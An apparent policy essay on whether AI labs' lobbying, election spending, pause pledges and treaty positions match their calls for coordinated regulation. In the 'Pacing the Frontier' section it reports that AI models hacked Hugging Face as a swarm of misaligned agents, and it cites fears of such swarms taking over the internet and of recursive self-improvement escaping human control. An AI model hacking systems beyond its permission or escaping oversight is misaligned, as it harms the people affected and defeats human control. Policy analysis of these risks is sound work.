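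OpenAI had offered only voluntary cooperation in March 2025, so the mandatory test in its plan is a real concession. The test would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones, and government experts would examine a model before the public could use it. OpenAI's plan was stronger on this point than Anthropic's draft, which relied on evaluators that the labs could pay. But a developer that received an alarming result could still release the model, restrained mainly by embarrassment or the prospect of a lawsuit.

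Tying a test to public release leaves another gap. The blueprint describes early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and calls it "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" (quoted by thezvi). A company could use such a system internally for months without releasing it, so the test would come too late to catch the danger. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use.

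OpenAI's September request for evaluation gates before deployment may go further. If a gate would block the release of a model that fails its evaluation, the company has mostly returned to its 2023 position. If the gate only requires that an evaluation take place, the request adds little to the June blueprint. In that case, the government would learn more about the biology model's danger from CAISI than it would under Anthropic's draft, but it would gain no new power to stop the release.

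## Money and private lobbying

Spending records and private documents are closer to the hockey players' secret ballots than letters and endorsements are, but they have limits too. Federal law requires a company to report every quarter how much it spent on lobbying, which bills and issues its lobbyists raised, and which parts of the government they contacted. The company doesn't have to say which side it took, so a filing can list a safety bill without showing whether the company supported or opposed it.

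Private documents show labs' positions on regulation, but few become public, and the people who leak them choose which ones. Accounts of private conversations are even weaker evidence, because they often come from someone who was not present or who will not be named.

### Federal lobbying totals

Anthropic and OpenAI did little federal lobbying in 2023. The table combines their federal disclosures for 2023 and 2024 with newer figures. The newer figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from the Financial Times, as reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a news item from the Norwegian site Digi.no. Meta's figure is the sum of the first-quarter total in Fortune (2026) and the second-quarter total from Issue One, a political reform group.

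| | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | $2.22 million |
| Google | Similar rate to 2026 | Similar rate to 2026 | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | About $19 million | About $24 million | About $13 million |

Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Meta had spent almost exactly the same amount a year earlier, so the growth came mainly from the two younger labs.

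Even these totals are uncertain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total only $4.4 million. Issue One also gives $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, in the second quarter alone, which is hard to reconcile with $6.5 million for Google over six months. The groups probably count different filings.

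Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in lobbying spending fits the coordination defense, since a lab that wants binding rules would be expected to pay lobbyists to seek them. But Anthropic also had urgent commercial reasons to lobby. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios. In June, the government used export controls to force one of its models off the market. A company that cared only about selling its products would also have lobbied hard that quarter. The totals show that the labs now have the money to influence a law, but they show very little about how the labs use it.

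### Who paid for the election campaigns

Election spending is better evidence of positions, because the groups behind it have published aims and pick candidates to support or defeat. Two networks dominated AI-related spending on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First Action, launched a few months later, wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. Meta has its own committees, which work in state elections.

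| | Company money | Executives' own money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Perplexity, an AI search company | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | $40 million from Anthropic, not for use in elections | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Meta's committees | Meta | None known |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo. In August, Fortune (2026) put their contribution at $50 million, but on October 1 *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". The $50 million probably includes a pledge. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg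 Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in its filings. Pledges may explain that difference too.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, has no employee-funded committee and does not direct Leading the Future. Nothing in the public filings contradicts this. Brockman's gifts are therefore strong evidence of what one of OpenAI's most senior people wants from Congress, but weaker evidence of what the company wants. They still matter for this test because the coordination defense is a claim about what a lab's leaders would accept. A lab president who would welcome binding rules on every lab has little reason to give $25 million to a campaign for light ones. The group wants regulation to be light as well as national, so a preference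 for a single federal law would not fully explain his support.

Anthropic gave company money openly, starting with $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it wanted the group to promote, including transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) went further, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to penalize unsafe practices and eventually slow or block dangerous releases.

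Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred the use of its first gift for campaign advertisements, but disclosed the restriction only in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Many people had assumed the gift would pay for such advertisements, and by then the group that received it had benefited for two months from looking like an equal opponent to Leading the Future.

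The restriction does not fully separate Anthropic's money from elections. Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that may campaign for candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit. The gift therefore lets the group legally campaign more, though Anthropic may not have intended this.

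It is hard to tell who the other donors are, because Public First Action does not publish their names. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its leader, Brad Carson, told reporters that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google. The super PACs it works with must name their donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found Amodei's $1 million in their filings, and more than $2 million in all from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law caps their gifts at $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

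Meta announced a California political committee in August 2025 and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, a month later, both to support state candidates who favor lighter rules on AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. Because this is corporate money, it can be read directly as the company's position, unlike Brockman's gifts. Meta has never relied much on the coordination defense, and it put more company money into politics than Anthropic, which backed stricter rules.

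### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future made him its main target. It spent about $8 million against him, largely because his original version of the act was more aggressive than the one the governor signed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The group supported the final law but objected to the stronger version, which would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

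Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks such campaigns are partly a message to other politicians. He reads Leading the Future's as a warning that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. Bores similarly complained during the race that the spending would deter other legislators, according to Newsday. If they are right, the campaign undermined the coordination defense in a way no single letter could, because a lab waiting for common rules needs politicians willing to propose them.

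Public First Action's network spent even more on his behalf. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million from groups that favor AI safety rules. Other counts are lower, apparently because they include fewer groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes $21.3 million in his primary to the two networks together, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

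The headline description of a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI is too simple. OpenAI gave nothing, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections. Much of the money for Bores passed through Jobs and Democracy PAC, which received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter, and nobody outside the group knows who originally gave it. But Amodei's personal donation probably helped Bores, because he gave it to Public First PAC, which raised $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy.

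Amodei paid to help elect Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which is a little surprising because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly criticized the bill a year earlier. Amodei may have changed his mind about rules like the release ban, or he may have preferred Bores to the alternative. Either way, the bill could have blocked his own company's products, so helping to elect its sponsor is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing SB 53 was.

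Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had spent $10 million supporting him, so Leading the Future can't claim much credit for the result. The group also did not get a nominee who opposed AI rules. Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

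### What the spending achieved

CNBC found that by the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost. All of Public First Action's candidates except Bores had also won. These records are less impressive than they look. A group can build a high success rate by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains of the cryptocurrency industry's committees. Such donations may still earn the candidates' goodwill.

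Both networks mostly avoided the harder test of contested general election races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to these races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

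Voters often could not have known what the money was for. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from a Leading the Future affiliate that promoted a congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not mention AI, only technology investment that would help to "defeat China". An election result after such a campaign is almost no evidence of whether the public wants AI regulation.

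The two networks' stated policies are also closer than their fight suggests. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws and pointed to its support for the final RAISE Act. Carson said preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. They disagree about how much federal regulation Congress must offer before it overrides state laws, the same question that divided the labs over the moratorium.

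### Trade associations

A company can also leave opposition to its trade associations. Google and Meta belong to both CCIA, which opposed SB 53, and NetChoice, which attacked the audits in the Great American AI Act draft. Google itself took no recorded position on SB 53, and DeepMind calls for industry-wide safeguards.

Google may have disagreed with its associations in private. They represent many companies with different interests, and Google belongs to them for reasons that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Outsiders can't see which members asked for which objection. But a lab that wants common rules can easily tell legislators when an association does not speak for it. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz did something similar over the 2025 moratorium. Google's silence while its associations fought disclosure and audits is modest evidence that it did not want those rules much.

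### OpenAI's paper for European officials

The clearest document on a lab's private position before 2026 is an OpenAI paper on the European Union's AI Act, which Time published in June 2023. OpenAI had sent the paper to EU officials in September 2022, when legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", a label that brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

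When the paper became public, Altman was touring the world and calling for AI regulation, and had just proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate. Time reported that the text the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and that it also matched OpenAI's requests on other points. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence is uncertain.

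OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to describe how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that the law and the technology had changed a great deal since. The reply is partly persuasive, because the paper came eight months before Altman's Senate testimony and GPT-3 was too weak to cause the catastrophes he warned about. A company could reasonably oppose strict duties for that model and favor licenses for much more powerful ones.

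But OpenAI's argument went beyond GPT-3. It wanted the duties to depend on how customers used a model, which moves much of the burden from the few companies that build such models to the many that use them. The coordination defense depends on rules that bind the builders. Altman publicly proposed such rules, but the paper shows that OpenAI had already resisted a milder version when a legislature was considering one.

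### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home in August, while Encode was sponsoring SB 53. OpenAI sought his private communications about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

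OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups that sided with him. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had commented on how to make it consistent with other rules. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

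Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about funding, since a litigant may ask whether an opponent is behind a supposedly independent group. It explains less well the request about SB 53, which was not part of the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great". OpenAI's motive remains disputed, and the subpoenas were legal documents, not a statement about regulation. But small nonprofits had to hire lawyers while working on a bill that OpenAI wanted to change, and the company's leaders could have foreseen this.

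### How policy experts describe industry influence

Experts on AI policy tend to describe subtler methods than the subpoenas and campaign money that attract attention. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 of them about regulatory capture in the United States. The table shows how many mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
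|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing research and researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials deferring to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. This differs from the classic fear that large companies will use strict rules to shut out smaller ones. It fits the record on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which industry pressure made milder.

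The counts from the seventeen interviews measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works, and the study does not compare individual labs. It is most useful as a warning that spending totals can miss some kinds of influence. A lab can set the agenda by publishing a framework or lending experts to an agency, and little of that work appears in a lobbying disclosure. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is also agenda-setting, so whether this kind of influence is harmful depends on what the company is asking for.

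### Whether Anthropic is tougher on regulation in private

Some critics in the AI safety community allege that Anthropic opposes regulation more firmly in private than in public. One wrote that several people in Washington and Brussels had told him this about Anthropic and other labs. He asked his sources to go on the record with a specific claim, naming the speaker and the meeting, but they declined. Another critic later compiled a much longer list of allegations, many from unnamed people.

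The table grades the evidence for the main items. "Documented" means anyone can read the text, "attributed" means a named person makes the charge, and "anonymous" means the only public evidence is an unnamed source's word.

| Allegation about Anthropic | Grade | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| It asked California to narrow enforcement before harm occurs | Documented | Its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 |
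| Clark exaggerated the RAISE Act's danger to small companies | Documented | His public post and the bill's $100 million threshold |
| Its SB 1047 amendments would have given more committees a chance to kill the bill | Attributed to Max Tegmark | Anthropic said it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety |
| It fought identity checks on computing customers for Amazon's sake | Request documented, motive anonymous | Amazon is a major investor and sells computing |
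| Its leaders discouraged support for state laws until staff objected | Anonymous | None public |
| It argued against mandatory safety policies in private European meetings | Anonymous | None public |
| Clark urged Representative Obernolte to override state AI laws in December 2024 | Anonymous | Amodei's 2025 op-ed accepted preemption by a federal transparency standard |
| It might join other labs to weaken the EU's code of practice for AI models | Anonymous warning | Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign the code |

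Anthropic did take the documented actions, but it took them in public, so they can't show a gap between its public and private positions. Tegmark called the committee amendments "a cynical procedural move", which is a judgment about motive, and the letter is consistent with both his account and Anthropic's. The company's spokesperson replied that the bill as it stood could hurt American competitiveness and that Anthropic wanted to move it away from approaches that were not adaptable enough.

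The anonymous stories are harder to weigh. They might circulate even if false, because an advocate who wants a strong bill may hear a list of objections as opposition. Suppose there is an 80% chance that such stories would circulate if Anthropic really were more hostile in private, and a 50% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which would raise a prior probability of 50% to about 62%. Several unnamed sources add less evidence than they seem to if they heard the story from one another.

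The claim about Clark deserves a little more weight than the others because it is specific and fits what Anthropic said publicly six months later. If true, it also counts against Anthropic's October 2026 statement that the company had maintained since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard should override state safety laws. How much it counts would still depend on what Clark wanted Congress to pass in exchange, which the allegation does not include.

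Anthropic's defenders can answer the charge of hypocrisy more simply by noting that the company's public position was also mild for much of this period. The critic who first reported the private complaints also noted that Amodei and Clark openly opposed strong regulation. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the law should require tests and audits during training, and that models should have to meet standards before release. A year later, Anthropic opposed state-set standards in California, and in 2025 Amodei asked for little beyond transparency. This retreat was public, and he has openly defended it.

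Members of Anthropic's policy team have also reportedly told skeptics that there was politics the skeptics didn't know about. That may well be true, since legislators often negotiate in confidence, but outsiders would have to trust evidence they can't see. Even the harshest critic concedes that the other large labs behaved worse over SB 1047, and that Anthropic's final letter weakened the case of opponents who predicted disaster.

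The best evidence for the allegation is the confidential draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in the fall of 2026. When the company announced its second donation to Public First Action in July, it called for governments to be able to block dangerous models, but the draft made that power much harder to use than Anthropic's public framework had. Unlike the anonymous reports, the draft came from the company itself, although Amodei has since disowned part of it. Anthropic could settle many of the remaining charges by publishing the comments and draft language it sends to legislators.

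## International agreements and a coordinated slowdown

The coordination defense depends on restraint by every serious developer, including some in China. State laws barely reach the Chinese developers, and Congress could reach them only indirectly, for example by restricting the chips they can buy. Restraint by all serious developers therefore requires an agreement between governments, so the labs' conduct on such agreements is the most direct evidence of whether they want the coordinated restraint they say they want.

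A lab can easily fake support for a coordinated slowdown, because it can safely offer to stop under a treaty that nobody is negotiating. The US government has been hostile to the idea of such a treaty. At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of its delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A lab's efforts to make a treaty possible are better evidence of its sincerity than its offer to stop.

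### Anthropic's conditional pledge

The most explicit offer came on June 4, 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the piece describes how much AI already speeds up the company's work. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the trend continues, AI systems could eventually design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Small faults could then compound from one model to the next until people lost control.

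Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It did not quite promise to do so itself, but wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did the same and systems existed to check that they really had.

A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers this harder than ordinary arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as a sign that verification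 is possible in principle, but adds that such regimes took decades to build.

The earlier payoff table gives a rough estimate of how reliable verification has to be. Two labs that both restrain themselves get 3 each. A lab that secretly keeps training gets 4 if nobody notices, and 1 if inspectors catch it and the race resumes. If they catch it with probability d, the expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d, which is less than 3 when d is above one third. Anthropic thinks that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". If that lead were worth 10 instead of 4, the expected payoff would be 10 − 9d, and inspectors would have to catch about 78% of secret runs to deter cheating.

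The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Techzine, a technology news site, called it untenable, partly because the Chinese lab DeepSeek could ignore a plea from Washington. These are good reasons to doubt a pause will happen, but they don't show that Anthropic was insincere. If DeepSeek carried on, Anthropic's condition for pausing would not be met and it could carry on too, which also means the pledge commits Anthropic to little.

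Anthropic's case against stopping alone is milder here than in step 3 of the coordination defense. Anthropic accepts that one lab could pause immediately, but thinks this would mostly change which lab leads, without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown among American labs, which would use up part of their lead over China, is an option between a lone pause and a global one. Amodei took up that idea in September.

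### From the June pledge to a speed limit

Anthropic promised to organize conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies in the following months, publish the results, and help build the systems needed for a verified pause. The most visible step that summer was "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that two nonprofits organized and published on July 28. According to Notebookcheck, its core is a one-sentence request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

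More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, signed a specific request to a government for the means to slow AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies. Granting the request would help satisfy Anthropic's conditions. But it didn't call for an actual slowdown, so a lab could sign it and keep racing until the tools existed.

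Amodei (2026) went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

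He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

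Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of everyone else. In a post the same day, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit such evaluators. Hassabis also agreed publicly, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. President Trump rejected the idea within days and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) notes that by September 17 neither Altman nor Musk had defended his position.

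Public agreement of this kind has a poor record. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and launched xAI the same year. Altman's promise on evaluators is better evidence because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. His objection holds for a voluntary scheme. Amodei partly answered it in November, when he included evaluators in the outline for federal law in the second part of his essay.

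The outline, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Developers could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. They would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Parekh thought this was the first time the head of a frontier lab had proposed such a speed limit.

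This proposal is the closest any lab has come to asking for the kind of law that the coordination defense would predict, because it restrains development itself. It is also far stronger than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress weeks earlier, which required the government to show a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei now wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that he opposes any weakening of liability. But the proposal is an outline rather than a bill, and Anthropic's lobbyists have yet to show that they will press for the same terms.

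Anthropic also took steps alone. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It also began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In that analogy, Amodei proposed slowing to 50, but the only safe course was to stop. Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six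 14-day waits would then total at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

The longer wait would also probably use up America's lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. A law on his terms would therefore eventually need either China's cooperation or something that slows China down. If everyone else is exempted once the lead is gone, the speed limit ends just when models are most dangerous.

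Amodei also wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. A verified global pause would remove the first reason but not the other two. Anthropic therefore seems less likely to act on its June pledge if the conditions were ever met, at least as far as the pledge concerned a pause rather than a slowdown.

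### The share offering

Some critics connected these warnings with Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that a lab valued at almost $1 trillion was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The Miami Herald published a similar observation, that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". A warning that a company's models may soon build their successors also advertises the models. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the offering.

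The commercial explanation fits the June statement, which required nothing of Anthropic until others acted. It fits the delay to pretraining less well, because six weeks matter when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic had gone public at $83 a share, and its stock rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that visible restraint may harm a lab less than the investor argument implies.

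Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". So a lab could delay an offering for safety, although OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which made waiting easier.

### What antitrust law allows

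The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few types as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. In the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause could easily fall into that group, because in form it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

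He compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model's failure on a safety test leads its developer, and then others, to pause similar work. If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the legal risk is low because the labs have made no agreement. The risk is high if they sign a formal pact. If each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failure still reduces another's output. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best proof that the labs have made an agreement.

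A court might not accept the argument that the pause was necessary for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. Felstead thinks catastrophic AI risks might persuade a court to be more lenient, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

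In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver and for the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Altman thought safety work need not wait for an exemption. He is right about work that each lab can do by itself, including admitting evaluators, but the part of Amodei's plan that needed legal help was a joint limit on the speed of development.

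In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, since dominant companies allowed to discuss how fast they develop products could also protect their profits. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but thinks a narrow one could work if its conditions kept companies from using it as cover for collusion.

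On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the replies of September 12, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers also cite the July petition. Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, but even a weak suit gives lawyers a reason to keep labs from talking to each other.

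Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They had little basis for objecting to the lobbying, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, generally allows companies to lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition between them. Felstead adds that if a statute required developers to stop at certain thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

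Antitrust law can therefore be a good reason for a lab not to sign a private pact, but it doesn't justify failing to seek a public rule. If anything, it makes the lobbying test stricter, because legislation is the legally safest way to get the restraint the labs say they want.

### Agreements the labs have joined

The table compares three existing agreements and one that Britain has proposed.

| | Leading developers | Binding? | Limit on development? |
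|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu | No | Yes, at thresholds each company sets |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft; xAI in part; Meta refused | Voluntary to sign, but a binding law lies behind it | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | No | No |
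| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | None yet; Britain is seeking agreement between governments | Undecided | None in the outline |

Sixteen companies initially made the Seoul commitments, and a few others later joined, including two more from China. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, this is stricter than anything in SB 53, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its RSP, which made some of its commitments depend on competitors, is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* concluded that voluntary commitments "simply won't work".

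The European code has more force. It helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Signatories promise to develop or release their most capable models only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Each company applies its own criteria, but a regulator can question its judgment before anyone is hurt.

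Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full, although OpenAI had lobbied to soften the underlying AI Act and Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Their signatures are modest evidence of sincerity, because the companies would have had to obey the Act anyway and the code makes compliance simpler. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to the labs' case for coordinated restraint, and rejected those on transparency and copyright. The first published list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

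Trump called the one-page White House accord of September 29, 2026 "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. In Basu's summary, the companies are to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

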